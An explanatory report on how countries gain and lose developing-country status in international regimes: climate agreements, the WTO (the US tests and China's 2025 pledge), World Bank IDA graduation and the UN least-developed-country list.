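The Paris Agreement does not mention the annexes. Every country must submit a target, but it chooses its own in light of "different national circumstances". Developed countries "should" lead with absolute emissions cuts across their whole economies, and the agreement encourages developing countries to move towards such cuts over time. It does not define either group.

This comes close to self-declaration. Devpolicy's *How undifferentiated is the Paris Agreement?* (2016) pointed out that South Korea, Mexico and Singapore had all submitted targets of the kind reserved for developing countries, and that nothing would stop a country from doing so indefinitely. South Korea has since adopted an absolute target, and in 2025 China announced its first, a cut of 7 to 10% from its peak emissions by 2035. Both went further than they had to, and neither gave up its developing status.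 As with the Kigali Amendment, duties grew while the categories stayed the same, but here each government chose its own target and no other party can hold it to a schedule.

The old division is much stronger in finance. Rich countries had been asking for a wider group of donors since before Paris. In 2024 the parties agreed on a goal of $300 billion a year by 2035 for developing countries, within a broader aim of $1.3 trillion from public and private sources. IISD's *COP 30 Outcome* repeats both figures. Developed countries are to take the lead on the $300 billion, and developing countries may contribute voluntarily. Under the decision, contributing does not affect any party's status as a developing country or a recipient. China or Saudi Arabia can therefore pay in without losing either status, but paying in will never graduate them.

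The parties met again in Antalya in November 2026 and failed to agree on an overall political declaration. The EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected the final text, which had no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels, while many developing countries complained about the lack of progress on finance, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). The country categories were not the main dispute, and the rejected draft, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), still had developed countries taking the lead. The parties also failed to agree on how to take decisions, and that item goes to next year's conference, according to Chatterjee and Kung's *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026).

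The United States, the largest economy on both lists, left the Paris Agreement in January 2026 and gave notice on 27 February that it was also withdrawing from the convention. The convention requires only one year's notice, so the withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, as the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) records. An Annex II country that wants to stop owing climate finance can therefore do so much faster by withdrawing than by the route Turkey took.

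## What happens when countries declare their own status at the WTO?

A WTO member can call itself developing for as long as it likes. In 2019 the United States proposed four tests that would have taken that choice away from about thirty members, but the decision needed consensus, so any of them could block it. Six members have nevertheless promised not to ask for special treatment in new agreements, mostly under American pressure: Taiwan in 2018, Brazil, Singapore and South Korea in 2019, Costa Rica by 2020, and China in September 2025. China, Brazil and Taiwan explicitly kept the special treatment they already had.

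### What the status is worth

The WTO gives developing members easier terms, which it calls special and differential treatment. These terms are spread across the individual agreements, so the value of developing status depends on what negotiators wrote into each one. The United Kingdom counts more than 75% of members as having access to them, according to *MC14 in Yaoundé* (Naidu, 2026), a survey of governments' positions for the South Centre, a research body that developing countries run.

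Farm subsidies show why a country's size matters. The usual cap for developing members is 10% of the value of farm output. A country with $10 billion of output may therefore spend $1 billion, which hardly affects world prices, while a country with $1 trillion of output could spend $100 billion.

Other members can challenge a country's claim to developing status, but they have little basis for doing so because there is no definition to cite. They have more power when a country joins, because existing members must approve its terms. China joined in 2001 as a developing country and had to accept a subsidy cap of 8.5% (Kanth, 2025, *China waives S&DT rights in WTO talks, reaffirms developing status*). Lenk's analysis for Sweden's National Board of Trade, *China renounces special and differential treatment as a developing country*, describes China's terms as far stricter than those of most other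 developing members. After a country has joined, the others get another chance only when they negotiate a new agreement and can refuse to include an exemption.

For most WTO provisions, a country counts as developing if it declares that it is, but some provisions use other methods. Cui Fan (2008), in *Who Are the Developing Countries in the WTO?*, distinguishes five methods of identifying developing members, including lists, classification, and selection by the countries that grant the special treatment. For instance, the WTO takes its list of least developed countries from the UN, and one agreement on subsidies sets an income threshold.

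### The four American tests

In January 2019 the United States argued in a paper, *Self Declared Development Status Risks Institutional Irrelevance*, that every negotiation had come to be about high standards for a few members and exemptions for the rest. It proposed a draft decision in February and revised it in November. The revised text, *Procedures to Strengthen the Negotiating Function of the WTO*, would have barred any member that met at least one of four tests from special treatment in current and future negotiations.

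The draft named no countries, but public lists and trade figures show which members it would have covered. The examples below are members that claimed developing status when the United States began its campaign.

| Test | Examples in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Member of the OECD, or in the process of joining | Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Israel, Mexico, South Korea, Turkey |
| Member of the G20, a forum of large economies | Argentina, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, South Korea, Turkey |
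| "High income" in the World Bank's classification for three years running | Brunei, Chile, Hong Kong, Israel, Kuwait, Macao, Qatar, Singapore, United Arab Emirates, Uruguay |
| At least 0.5% of world goods trade for three years running | Brazil, China, India, Malaysia, Mexico, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand, Vietnam |

World exports and imports of goods totaled roughly $39 trillion in 2018, so the fourth test would have covered any member with at least about $195 billion in goods trade.

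The tests measure different things. Qatar and Singapore met the income test, and both are richer per person than most developed members. China and India were below the World Bank's high-income line but met the G20 and trade tests. Vietnam, then a lower-middle-income country, would have lost access only because it traded so much. Argentina traded too little to meet the trade test and would have lost access only because it belonged to the G20, whose membership, like the climate convention's annexes, is a list drawn up in the 1990s.

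The draft was a fairly complete graduation rule. It had indicators, thresholds and a three-year persistence test for income and trade, and once adopted it would have applied without another vote. It had no provision for reversing graduation if a country that had graduated on income or trade later became poorer. It also had no transition period, but it hardly needed one because it did not change existing agreements. A member that graduated could still ask for help with "particular needs" in a negotiation, so South Korea could have kept bargaining over rice.

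WTO members never adopted the draft. The General Council, where all members sit, decides by consensus, so adoption would have needed the agreement of China, India and every other country that stood to lose. IISD's *WTO Debate on Future of “Differentiation” Highlights Challenges in Upcoming Negotiating Agenda*, written a few weeks after the first version, already described adoption as unlikely.

### The case for letting countries choose

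China, India, South Africa and Venezuela replied within weeks in a joint paper. They called self-declaration a fundamental WTO rule and the most appropriate way to classify members, according to Raja's summary for Third World Network, *The continued relevance of S&DT in favour of South countries* (2019). Bolivia, Cuba, Kenya, Laos, Pakistan and the Central African Republic later joined them. According to IISD, the group accused unnamed members of using selective data to deny a gap that remained "firmly entrenched", and argued that the WTO faced worse dangers. One was that its Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, would soon collapse because the United States was blocking new judges.

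China's best argument is income per person. Its delegate told the General Council in October 2025 that, with GDP per person as a core criterion, China was "of course still a developing member" (Permanent Mission of China to the WTO, *China's Statement at October 6-7, GC Meeting*, 2025). China's economy is the world's second largest because it has 1.4 billion people, and a large population does not make each person richer.

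That is a good reason to give poor farmers time to adjust, but a weaker one for exempting their government from subsidy limits, since the effect on foreign competitors depends on the total subsidy, not the amount per head. The right indicator therefore depends on the duty. Income per person is some guide to what a country can afford, while its share of trade is a better guide to how much its policies affect others.

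The income argument also doesn't suit every member of the coalition that uses it. It doesn't support the claims to developing status of Singapore or the Gulf states, and the African members don't want an income test. Naidu records the African Group's view that World Bank income measures miss structural weaknesses such as dependence on a few commodities. The defenders of self-declaration therefore agree on keeping it, but probably could not agree on a criterion to replace it.

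### The members that gave up future benefits

Taiwan gave up its developing-member status before the American tests existed. According to the Taipei Times (2018), it had taken part as a developing member since joining in 2002, and Dennis Shea, the US ambassador to the WTO, disclosed the change at a Washington seminar on 12 October 2018. Taiwan's economics minister assured legislators that its existing rights would not change (Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's 'developed' status will not affect its WTO rights* (2018)). A vice minister suggested that the change could help Taiwan's bid to join the CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries (Focus Taiwan's *WTO 'developed' status to help Taiwan CPTPP push* (2018)).

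Brazil got a more explicit bargain. On 19 March 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro agreed to begin forgoing special treatment in WTO negotiations, and President Donald Trump declared support for Brazil's entry to the OECD. The two governments' joint statement, on the White House website, presents the promises side by side, and CSIS's *Trade Outcomes from the Trump-Bolsonaro Meeting* describes them as an exchange. Brazil's foreign ministry said two weeks later that the flexibilities in existing agreements would not change, according to Agência Brasil (2019). The OECD did not open accession talks with Brazil until January 2022.

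The United States then turned from offers to threats. In a July 2019 memorandum, the president complained that seven of the world's ten richest economies per person claimed developing status. He gave the WTO 90 days to make substantial progress. If it did not, the United States would stop treating countries as developing if it judged their claims improper, and would not support their entry to the OECD.

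Singapore made its promise that September, giving up little because it charges almost no tariffs. South Korea followed on 25 October, the week the deadline ran out. It had already been accepting full obligations outside farming and fishing, according to Asia Society's *China's Developing Country Status in the WTO*. Its government told farmers that the promise covered only future negotiations and that it would still try to protect sensitive products such as rice. Costa Rica, which was completing its entry to the OECD, had made a similar promise by 2020.

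Pressure evidently worked on governments that wanted a benefit from the United States or feared losing one, but it did not produce a rule. Each government kept the right to decide its own status, and the members have not agreed on any legal consequence for changing that decision.

### What China gave up in September 2025

Premier Li Qiang announced in New York on 23 September 2025 that China would not seek new special and differential treatment in current and future WTO negotiations. China kept its developing country status, and its WTO envoy called status and treatment "related but distinct". Some headlines were wrong on this point, including that of the Associated Press report that quotes the envoy, *China gives up WTO developing country status in face of U.S. tariffs* (Moritsugu and Keaten, 2025).

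China's Permanent Mission to the WTO set limits on China's promise, saying that China keeps its rights under existing agreements and remains a developing country at the WTO and everywhere else. That status preserves its position in the ozone and climate regimes. According to Kanth, China's paper also preserved "agreed solutions with other members in current negotiations", so the promise about current talks may have exceptions.

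The promise mostly extended what China was already doing. China had claimed no special treatment in the talks on regulating services or on waiving patents for Covid-19 vaccines, and had offered to forgo it in the second round of talks on fishing subsidies if other members met its core concerns. Several negotiators told Kanth that the decision might mean little while so few WTO talks were under way. Lenk, however, thinks China lost a tactical advantage, since it can no longer demand softer terms in new agreements.

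No government announced a concession in return, although China was then in trade talks with the Trump administration. The United States first responded that the move was "about time", according to TRT World's *Why did China give up the title of ‘developing country’?* (2025). Monicken's *U.S. criticizes China’s forgoing of developing country benefits* (2025) reports that at the General Council on 7 October, the United States argued that China had acted only when there was "hardly anything left to lose", and blamed China's "abuse" of its status for part of the breakdown in negotiations. The United States also called the announcement very confusing and took it as confirmation that China's earlier claims had been unjustified.

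More than 50 members spoke, and they drew opposite conclusions from China's step. Kanth's *US & China clash over trade turbulence, S&DT, future of MTS* (2025) reports that Japan wants China to also stop invoking the special treatment it obtained when it joined, while Brazil and Jamaica see the step as proof that each developing country may choose for itself. India did not speak. The British delegate welcomed the step and encouraged China "and others" to consider further ones, according to the UK government's *WTO General Council October 2025* (2025).

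### Yaoundé and the reform talks

WTO members discussed eligibility again before their ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. The United States, the EU, the UK and Paraguay wanted objective criteria. The African Group rejected any forced graduation based on income. Only voluntary withdrawal had support on both sides. China was open to it, and so was the group of African, Caribbean and Pacific states, provided that one country's withdrawal set no precedent for others. Naidu reports that the UK proposed making withdrawals legally binding and recording them in a register. This would have turned promises like China's into obligations, but only for countries that volunteered.

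At the conference, the United States blamed self-designation for the WTO's dysfunction, and China warned that outside criteria would marginalise the most vulnerable members, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute. Ministers did not finalise a mandate for reform. Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* reported that the draft declaration circulated on 28 March would still have left substantive recommendations to the next conference. The meeting ended without an overall declaration, and its chair said "we ran out of time" (World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé*, 2026).

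Ministers did agree, more narrowly, to make the existing special provisions in the agreements on food safety and technical standards work better. In July the General Council added a decision on technology transfer to the least developed countries. On 26 November members discussed import restrictions during payments crises and the rules for valuing goods at customs, according to the WTO's *Members consider pragmatic approaches to talks on special and differential treatment* (2026). These decisions and discussions all concerned the treatment developing countries receive, not which countries qualify for it.

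Eligibility is now part of the development track of the wider reform talks. The WTO reported that the ambassador in charge of that track was still holding small meetings in October 2026 to identify themes for discussion. The next ministerial conference is due in 2028. Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026) suggests that members are keeping the discussion alive, or "treading water", until real progress is politically possible.

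### Scheduling each duty separately

The WTO has one agreement that largely avoids the quarrel. The Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since February 2017, obliges members to make customs procedures simpler and faster. A developing member still declares its own status, but the status no longer determines its deadlines. It goes through the agreement provision by provision and puts each one into a category:

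- Category A: it will comply when the agreement takes effect (a least developed country has one more year).
- Category B: it needs more time, and sets a date.
- Category C: it needs more time and outside help, and sets a date after arranging the help with donors.

Suppose a country already publishes its import rules online but has no "single window", a system through which traders submit all their documents once. It can put publication in Category A and the single window in Category C, with a 2030 deadline and a donor to pay for the software. A richer neighbour can put both in Category A. Neither has to argue about whether the other counts as a developing country, and both eventually have the same obligations.

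The dates are binding but can be extended. A developing country that is going to miss one must give notice 120 days ahead, and its first extension is automatic if it asks for no more than 18 months. The least developed countries must give 90 days' notice, and their first extension is automatic if they ask for no more than three years. A country that still lacks the capacity for a Category C duty can ask a group of experts to examine its case.

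According to Kanth, China put 94% of the provisions in category A, four in B and none in C, and says it carried out the four well ahead of schedule. By 2022, five years after the agreement took effect, more than two-thirds of the commitments across the membership were in effect, with the least developed countries furthest behind. These figures are based on the dates that governments notify, so they show that countries scheduled real duties but don't measure how well every border post performs them.

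The EU wants to apply the lessons more widely, especially the link between duties and assistance, but they may not transfer easily. Faster customs clearance mainly benefits the country that introduces it, so a government has little reason to pick a distant date. Cutting farm or fishing subsidies largely benefits foreigners, while the losses fall on voters at home, so a government free to choose its own date would have good reason to choose a late one.

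### Does self-declaration block new agreements?

Letting countries declare their own status makes joining the WTO easier. A country can enter and accept most of the rules without first conceding that it is rich, and the WTO now has 166 members. Members also reached two major agreements without settling which countries count as developing. One covers customs. The other, a 2022 agreement against the most harmful fishing subsidies, took effect in September 2025.

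The harm is clearest when an agreement has to change the behaviour of large developing countries. In 2019 the United States pointed out that China, Indonesia, Peru, India, Vietnam and the Philippines were all among the ten largest producers of wild-caught sea fish, as IISD noted. A subsidy agreement that exempted them would do little for fish stocks. In the second round of the fisheries subsidy talks, on subsidies that build up fishing fleets, India asked for a 25-year exemption, and the round has not produced an agreement. Paraguay, a developing member, also objects to self-declaration, saying that classification without objective criteria makes consensus on new rules impossible, according to Naidu.

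"Impossible" is too strong, and even the American government has not blamed the WTO's paralysis on status alone. In *Statement As Delivered by Ambassador Dennis Shea*, Shea (2020) called the causes "complex and varied", including the conduct of the Appellate Body and members' secrecy about their own policies. Lenk notes that experts disagree about how much claims to special treatment have changed the outcomes of past negotiations.

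The consensus rule probably does at least as much damage as self-declared status. Many developing countries, with China's support, want to bring an agreement on investment procedures into the WTO. India objects that the members never gave a joint mandate to negotiate it, and one objection is enough to block it. The American tests would have ended India's claim to special treatment in new agreements, but not its veto.

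## When does the World Bank stop lending to a country on IDA terms?

The World Bank stops lending to a country on IDA terms when the governments that oversee IDA decide the country can manage without cheap loans. Its loans become more expensive once its income per person passes a published cutoff, now $1,365 a year, but it can keep borrowing from IDA for decades after that. Of the 46 countries that have graduated, 13 later returned to IDA. The Bank has since become more cautious about graduating countries, and most of those that can borrow from IDA today are above the cutoff.

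### The two tests

The World Bank lends to governments through two institutions. The International Development Association (IDA) gives grants and very cheap loans, and relies partly on donations that governments renew every three years. The International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD) raises money in bond markets and lends it at close to market rates, mostly to middle-income countries.

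A country qualifies for IDA if it is poor, a bad credit risk, or both. The income test compares national income per person with the "operational cutoff", which the World Bank's *IDA Financing* page gives as $1,365 for the fiscal year ending in June 2027. The credit test is whether the country could service new foreign debt at market interest rates over the long term. According to the World Bank's *IDA20 Mid-Term Review* (2023), staff consider eight factors, including political risk, public debt and exchange rate policy.

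Together, the two tests sort countries into the groups below. The April 2026 loan terms come from *A Better Outcome for the Poorest* (Mathiasen, Landers and Martinez, 2026), a paper for the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank. The last column gives the share of a loan that amounts to a gift, compared with borrowing at 5%.

| Group | Income | Can it borrow from IBRD? | Typical loan | Gift share |
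|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDA-only | Normally below the cutoff | No | 1.28% interest, 31 years | 43% |
| Gap | Above the cutoff | No | 2.11% interest, 25 years | 30% |
| Blend | Usually above the cutoff | Yes, to a limited extent | From IDA, as for gap countries | 30% |
| Recent graduate | Usually above the cutoff | Yes, and no longer from IDA | Market-linked rate, up to 20 years | 3.5–6% |

On a loan of $100 million, moving from IDA-only to gap terms costs a country about $13 million, and graduating costs it at least $24 million more. Some IDA-only countries with heavy debts get grants instead of loans, so they have more to lose.

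### From the cutoff to the last loan

The first step is nearly automatic. If a country's income stays above the cutoff for more than two years and it is still a bad credit risk, the Bank moves it to the gap group and tightens its terms. The wait is useful because income figures can change for reasons other than economic growth. The World Bank's *FY26 Updated Country Income Classification for Analytical Purposes* (2025) reports that Namibia fell into a lower income class in 2025 although its economy had grown by 3.7%, mainly because the UN had raised its estimate of Namibia's population.

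To become a blend country, a gap country needs a favourable credit assessment from IBRD, and only its own government can request one. A government has some reason to ask, since it can then borrow from IBRD while its IDA terms stay the same. But graduation is the next step after blend status, and a government content with IDA's money can choose not to request the assessment.

Graduation is the last and most political step. IDA's deputies, who represent donor governments and other members, decide on it, usually at the end of a three-year funding round. They consider poverty, debt, institutions and exposure to shocks as well as income and creditworthiness. The World Bank says there is "no mechanical formula" for the timetable. Past graduates typically spent about two rounds, or six years, as blend countries, but Uzbekistan has been one since fiscal year 2002 and Pakistan since before 2000. A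 windfall can speed up graduation, as it did for Equatorial Guinea, which graduated in 1999 after discovering large oil reserves.

Graduation also affects old loans. Since 1987 IDA's contracts have included a clause that lets it speed up repayment. The current clause applies once a borrower has been above the cutoff for three years and is creditworthy for IBRD. IDA can then double the repayments of principal, though the borrower can choose to pay interest instead at the same overall cost. By 2023 IDA had used the clause on 18 countries, all of which had already graduated. Some blend countries appear to meet the conditions too, so in practice IDA has waited for the deputies' decision before using even this contractual power.

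### The countries that came back

Most of the 13 returns to IDA followed economic crises. Nine came between fiscal years 1989 and 1994, after falling oil prices, recessions and currency devaluations. Nigeria, for example, returned in 1989 because oil had become cheaper. Indonesia returned later because of the Asian financial crisis, Papua New Guinea because of a drought and a trade shock, and Syria because of civil war. Egypt, Indonesia and the Philippines recovered enough to graduate a second time.

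Most of the countries that returned to IDA were early graduates, according to the fiscal years in the World Bank's *IDA Graduates* list. Twelve of the 28 countries that first graduated by 1983 had returned by 2017, but only one of the 18 later graduates, Sri Lanka, has returned. The later graduates have had less time to get into trouble, and two of them, Moldova and Mongolia, needed temporary IDA help during the pandemic. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that the Bank's later caution helped.

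Dobronogov, Knack and Wilson (2020), in *Moving Up the Ladder*, studied how graduation decisions changed, using data on IDA-eligible countries from 1987 to 2016. Their pooled logit model treats each country in each year as one observation and estimates how its characteristics affect the odds that it has graduated. Throughout the period, richer, larger and more creditworthy countries were more likely to be graduates. After 1998, countries with longer life expectancy, less poverty, more urban populations and stronger institutions were also more likely to be graduates. This fits the researchers' account that the Bank widened its review after the returns of the 1990s. But these traits tend to go together, so the model cannot show which of them decided any particular case.

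Graduation can also be gradual. India received its last regular IDA credit in fiscal year 2014, and IDA then gave it transitional support, so it did not lose all its cheap finance at once.

Sri Lanka is the hardest case for the Bank's approach, because it graduated under the broader review in 2017 and needed IDA again five years later. The pandemic cut its income from tourism and workers abroad, and it defaulted on its foreign bonds. After the country lost access to IBRD loans, its Cabinet asked for IDA's help for what the President's Office of Sri Lanka called "a limited period". The World Bank (2022) approved the request on 5 December 2022 and cancelled the faster repayments on Sri Lanka's old loans.

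Sri Lanka's income was then $3,820 per person, about three times the cutoff of $1,255, so the Bank had to relax its income test. The countries that returned to IDA earlier had all been below the cutoff, as far as the data show. The Bank later proposed comparing the income of a country that wants to return with the average for gap and blend countries, excluding small states. That average was $2,226 in fiscal year 2024, so Sri Lanka would have failed this test too, although the Bank meant it only as a guide.

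In July 2026 the Bank reclassified Sri Lanka as an upper-middle-income country after its economy grew 5% in 2025, according to Outlook Business' *Sri Lanka Upgraded to Upper Middle Income Economy by World Bank*. The new classification does not end Sri Lanka's access to IDA, which depends on the country's creditworthiness.

### The exception for small states

Since 1985, small islands have been able to keep IDA's softest terms after passing the income cutoff. The argument is that a country with few people and one or two industries can lose much of its income to a single hurricane or bad tourist season, so lenders charge it more.

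Eighteen countries had received this exception by 2023, and only St Kitts and Nevis had left it, in 1994. In 2019 the Bank added a rule to tighten lending terms for islands that had been above its high-income line for three years, but made an allowance for those with debt problems. Four years later the rule had not changed any island's terms. Management then proposed lowering the line considerably and removing the debt allowance.

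IDA has since extended the exception to small states that are not islands, which made Belize, Suriname and Eswatini eligible. Eswatini had received its last IDA credit in 1975. Mathiasen and colleagues count eight small states with incomes above $7,855 per person, the level at which the Bank starts to discuss whether a country should stop borrowing even from IBRD. One of them is Guyana, an oil producer with an income of $20,140 per person. The Bank has suggested that Guyana could graduate in mid-2028.

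### What crossing the cutoff does to aid and growth

IDA's loan terms get only fairly mildly harder when a country crosses the cutoff, but the total loss of aid is much larger. Galiani, Knack and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Aid on Growth*, studied 35 countries that rose above the cutoff between 1987 and 2010, and found that aid fell by about 59% on average as a share of national income. Other donors tended to cut their aid too, rather than make up for IDA's cuts. Part of the fall came from income growth, which makes the same amount of aid a smaller share of national income.

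The researchers used this drop to estimate whether aid helps countries grow. This is normally hard to tell because donors often send more money to countries in trouble, which can make aid look harmful. The cutoff gives donors a reason to reduce aid that is unrelated to a country's troubles. They estimate that increasing aid by one percentage point of national income raises growth per person by about 0.35 percentage points a year. By that estimate, if a country received aid worth 5% of its income and lost 59% of that aid, its growth would slow by about one percentage point a year.

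The method assumes that crossing the cutoff affects growth only through aid. This is a strong assumption, because countries usually cross after several good years, and growth often slows after such a run anyway. The sample is also small and includes only countries that had done well enough to cross, so the result may not apply to poorer or stagnant ones. Still, the result gives governments near the cutoff a reason to worry about graduating, and perhaps to report a lower income.

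### Should fixed rules decide?

Mathiasen and colleagues think the Bank has become far too cautious. In fiscal year 2026, 47 of the 78 countries eligible for IDA were above the cutoff. Ten of the 13 gap countries had passed it before 2020, and Honduras was last below it in 2005. These dates probably understate the delay, because the researchers compared past incomes with the 2026 cutoff, which is higher than earlier ones.

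Crossing the cutoff no longer reliably leads to graduation. In about 2012 the same think tank expected 36 of the 81 countries then borrowing from IDA to pass the cutoff by 2025, according to Devex. Many did, but no country has graduated since Moldova and Mongolia in 2020.

IDA has a limited amount of money, so when countries stay on its terms, less is left for the poorest. From fiscal year 2020 to 2025, gap and blend countries received 42% of it, and IDA-only countries 54%. In fiscal year 2026, six of IDA's ten largest borrowers were gap or blend countries, and those six received about $8.8 billion of the $30.5 billion IDA committed. Blend countries are supposed to be moving towards IBRD, but they borrowed more than four times as much from IDA as from IBRD. Of the Bank's country strategies for blend countries, only Pakistan's mentioned graduation, and it predicted that this would not happen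 before 2035.

Mathiasen and colleagues also doubt the Bank's credit assessments, whose method it does not publish. The Bank considers Benin uncreditworthy, yet the country has sold five international bonds since 2020. They concede that bond sales are a crude measure, and their list of countries with bonds includes Sri Lanka, which defaulted in 2022.

They propose that published criteria, not a borrower's request, should move a country from gap to blend. They also model a rule for leaving IDA, with three tests:

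- income per person at least double the cutoff over two funding rounds
- a low or moderate risk of debt distress (trouble repaying)
- access to financial markets, as the IMF defines it

Under the proposal, a country that passed all three tests would move to IBRD's ordinary terms. Kosovo and Uzbekistan qualify on the proposal's figures. A country that passed two, such as Honduras or Bangladesh, would also move to IBRD, but could take part of its borrowing as a new kind of loan at 3% interest over 20 years. The gift share of that loan would be about 19%, between IDA's 30% for blend countries and IBRD's 6% or less, so the country's borrowing costs would rise less sharply when it graduated. A country that passed only one test would stay with IDA and borrow more from IBRD. High-income countries, currently only Guyana, would leave IDA regardless of the tests.

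The Bank has good reasons for caution. Half of IDA's countries are in debt distress or at high risk of it, and nearly 45% are fragile or affected by conflict, according to the World Bank's *Additions to IDA Resources* (2025). The cutoff has also fallen relative to world average income per person, from 17.4% when the Bank introduced it in fiscal year 1989 to 10.3% in 2024. If it had kept pace, it would have been $2,225 instead of $1,315, and many gap and blend countries would have been below it. A country can also fall back below the cutoff after many years above it. Nigeria had been above it since at least 2008, but its latest income figure is below the new cutoff of $1,365.

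These are strong arguments against graduating countries on income alone, which Mathiasen and colleagues propose only for high-income countries, but weaker ones against published tests that include debt and market access. Sri Lanka would probably have passed at least two of the three tests in 2017, so the proposed rule might well have graduated it too soon, as the Bank's case-by-case review did. An easy way back to IDA terms would have helped Sri Lanka under either system.

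Mathiasen and colleagues acknowledge that moving blend countries to IBRD also carries a financial risk. These countries supply about a third of the loan repayments that IDA lends out again, so moving them would eventually leave IDA with less money and weaker borrowers. IBRD would take on riskier loans and give up about $1 billion a year of its income to subsidise them.

Governments will start negotiating IDA's next funding round in early 2027, and the round will take effect in July 2028, according to the Center for Global Development's *Priming the Pump for a Successful IDA22*. Until they agree on a different rule, a gap country that does not want to become a blend country can still choose not to ask.

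## How does a country leave the UN list of least developed countries?

A country leaves the list after it passes two of three tests at two successive reviews, the UN accepts an expert committee's recommendation, and a preparatory period of about three years or more ends. Nine countries have left since the UN drew up the list in 1971, most recently Laos, on 24 November 2026. Bangladesh and Nepal were due to leave on the same day, but on 29 October the General Assembly postponed both departures to 24 November 2029.

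### What a place on the list is worth

The list now has 43 countries, known as LDCs. For those that export manufactured goods, the main benefit of being listed is preferential trade terms. The EU, for example, admits LDC goods without tariffs or quotas. About 73% of Bangladesh's goods exports benefit from LDC preferences, according to Times of Bangladesh's *Three-year LDC extension could give Bangladesh vital time for export reform* (2026).

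At the WTO, LDCs get longer deadlines than other developing members, for example under the customs agreement. They also do not have to protect patents on medicines until 2033, which helps Bangladesh's makers of generic drugs. Some funds, such as the Enhanced Integrated Framework for building up trade, mainly serve LDCs. IDA's loans do not depend on the list, so a country can keep borrowing after it leaves the list.

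### The three tests

The Committee for Development Policy, a group of independent experts who advise the UN, reviews the list every three years. It uses national income per person and two indices, which the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs describes in *2024 Country Snapshots* (2025). The human assets index combines six indicators of health and education, such as child mortality and literacy. The economic and environmental vulnerability index combines eight indicators, such as unstable exports and the share of people living in drylands. A higher score on this second index means a country is more vulnerable.

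These are the thresholds from the 2024 review, from the United Nations' *Identification of Eligible Countries* and *Least Developed Countries Category* pages:

| Criterion | To join the list | To leave it |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person | $1,088 or less | $1,306 or more |
| Human assets index | 60 or less | 66 or more |
| Vulnerability index | 36 or more | 32 or less |

A country joins the list only if it meets all three entry thresholds and its government agrees, and some that qualified have declined. To leave, it must pass two of the three exit thresholds at two reviews in a row. Global Policy Forum's *LDCs and Their Graduation* (2022) notes that leaving does not require the government's consent, though the UN considers its concerns.

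The thresholds for leaving the list are 10 or 20% beyond those for joining it, so that a country near the line does not keep moving on and off. With a single threshold of $1,088, a country whose income went from $1,070 to $1,100 and back to $1,080 would cross it twice. With the margin, its income would have to reach $1,306 before it counted towards leaving.

The rule for combining the tests widens the gap further. A country with an income of $2,000, a human assets score of 62 and a vulnerability score of 40 stays on the list if it is already there, because it passes only the income test. If it is off the list, it can't join, because its income and human assets score are both too high. This keeps the list stable, but it means that two countries with identical figures can be in different tiers.

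A country that does badly on the two indices can still graduate on income alone if it is much richer. Equatorial Guinea, an oil producer, left this way in 2017. At the 2021 review, this route required twice the ordinary income threshold, or $2,444, according to UN DESA (2021). It now requires three times the threshold, or $3,918. A country with an income of $3,000 and poor scores on both indices would have met the criteria in 2021 but not in 2024.

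The income figure is a three-year average. The UN Committee for Development Policy (2025) bases the income thresholds on the World Bank's line for low-income countries, so they rise over time. When deciding whether to recommend a country, the committee considers its scores, other information about the country, and its government's views.

### Nepal's figures

At the 2021 review, Nepal met the graduation criteria under the two-of-three rule even though its income was $1,027 per person, well below the threshold of $1,222. It scored 75 on human assets, where it needed at least 66, and 24.7 on vulnerability, where it needed 32 or less (Nepal Economic Forum gives all three figures). At the next review, its income was $1,300, six dollars below the new threshold of $1,306, according to UN DESA's *Country profile* (2025).

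Nepal first met the criteria in 2015, the year of a devastating earthquake. It met them again in 2018, when its income per person was only $745, but put off graduating because of the earthquake, according to Onlinekhabar. The committee recommended it for graduation in 2021, at the third attempt.

Better schools and clinics are good evidence that a country has developed, but weaker evidence that its exporters can cope with ordinary tariffs, as graduation requires. None of the three criteria measures this ability directly.

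### From recommendation to exit

The committee sends its recommendation to the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), a UN body of 54 elected member states. If ECOSOC endorses it, the General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, sets the exit date. Countries usually get three years to prepare, but Bangladesh, Laos and Nepal got five because of the pandemic.

A country can remain on the list for years after the committee recommends its removal. The committee first recommended removing Tuvalu, a low-lying Pacific island state, in 2012, but UN DESA's *The LDC category* (2025) still gives no exit date for it.

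A country stays on the list by default until the Assembly sets a graduation date, after which it leaves on that date unless the Assembly decides otherwise. Huda (2026) explained in *BD LDC graduation now faces UNGA test* that Bangladesh would have graduated on schedule without a new Assembly decision. The last stage of the UN process is therefore more automatic than IDA's, where a country keeps borrowing until the deputies decide otherwise.

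During the preparatory period, the government writes a "smooth transition strategy" for replacing the support it will lose. The UN Committee for Development Policy monitors the country before and after it leaves the list. In 2025 the committee monitored six countries that were preparing to leave and two that had recently left, according to its *Enhanced monitoring of countries that are graduating or have graduated* (2025).

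Some benefits then continue for a while:

- The EU keeps its duty-free scheme open to a graduate for three years. What an exporter can get after that depends on the EU's other preference schemes.
- A 2023 WTO decision encourages other importers to offer a transition period too, but does not oblige them to.
- A second WTO decision, from 2024, gives graduates three years to adjust to WTO rules, with continued technical assistance for LDCs.
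- The Enhanced Integrated Framework can support a graduate for up to five years.

The extra time at the WTO covers less than many LDCs wanted. Ministers meeting in Yaoundé in March 2026 failed to agree on extending several LDC flexibilities on subsidies, intellectual property and farming, according to *Bangladesh's LDC Graduation* (2026), an analysis by the Bangladeshi consultancy LightCastle Partners.

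### Who has left, and who got more time

The WTO (2026) lists all nine graduates: Botswana (1994), Cabo Verde (2007), the Maldives (2011), Samoa (2014), Equatorial Guinea (2017), Vanuatu (2020), Bhutan (2023), São Tomé and Príncipe (2024) and Laos (2026). Thirteen more countries are on the path to graduation. Laos left on the date the General Assembly had set in 2021. Its government had made graduation a national priority since 2000 and expressed no doubts about graduating in Xinhua's *Laos graduates from LDC status after decades of development progress* (2026).

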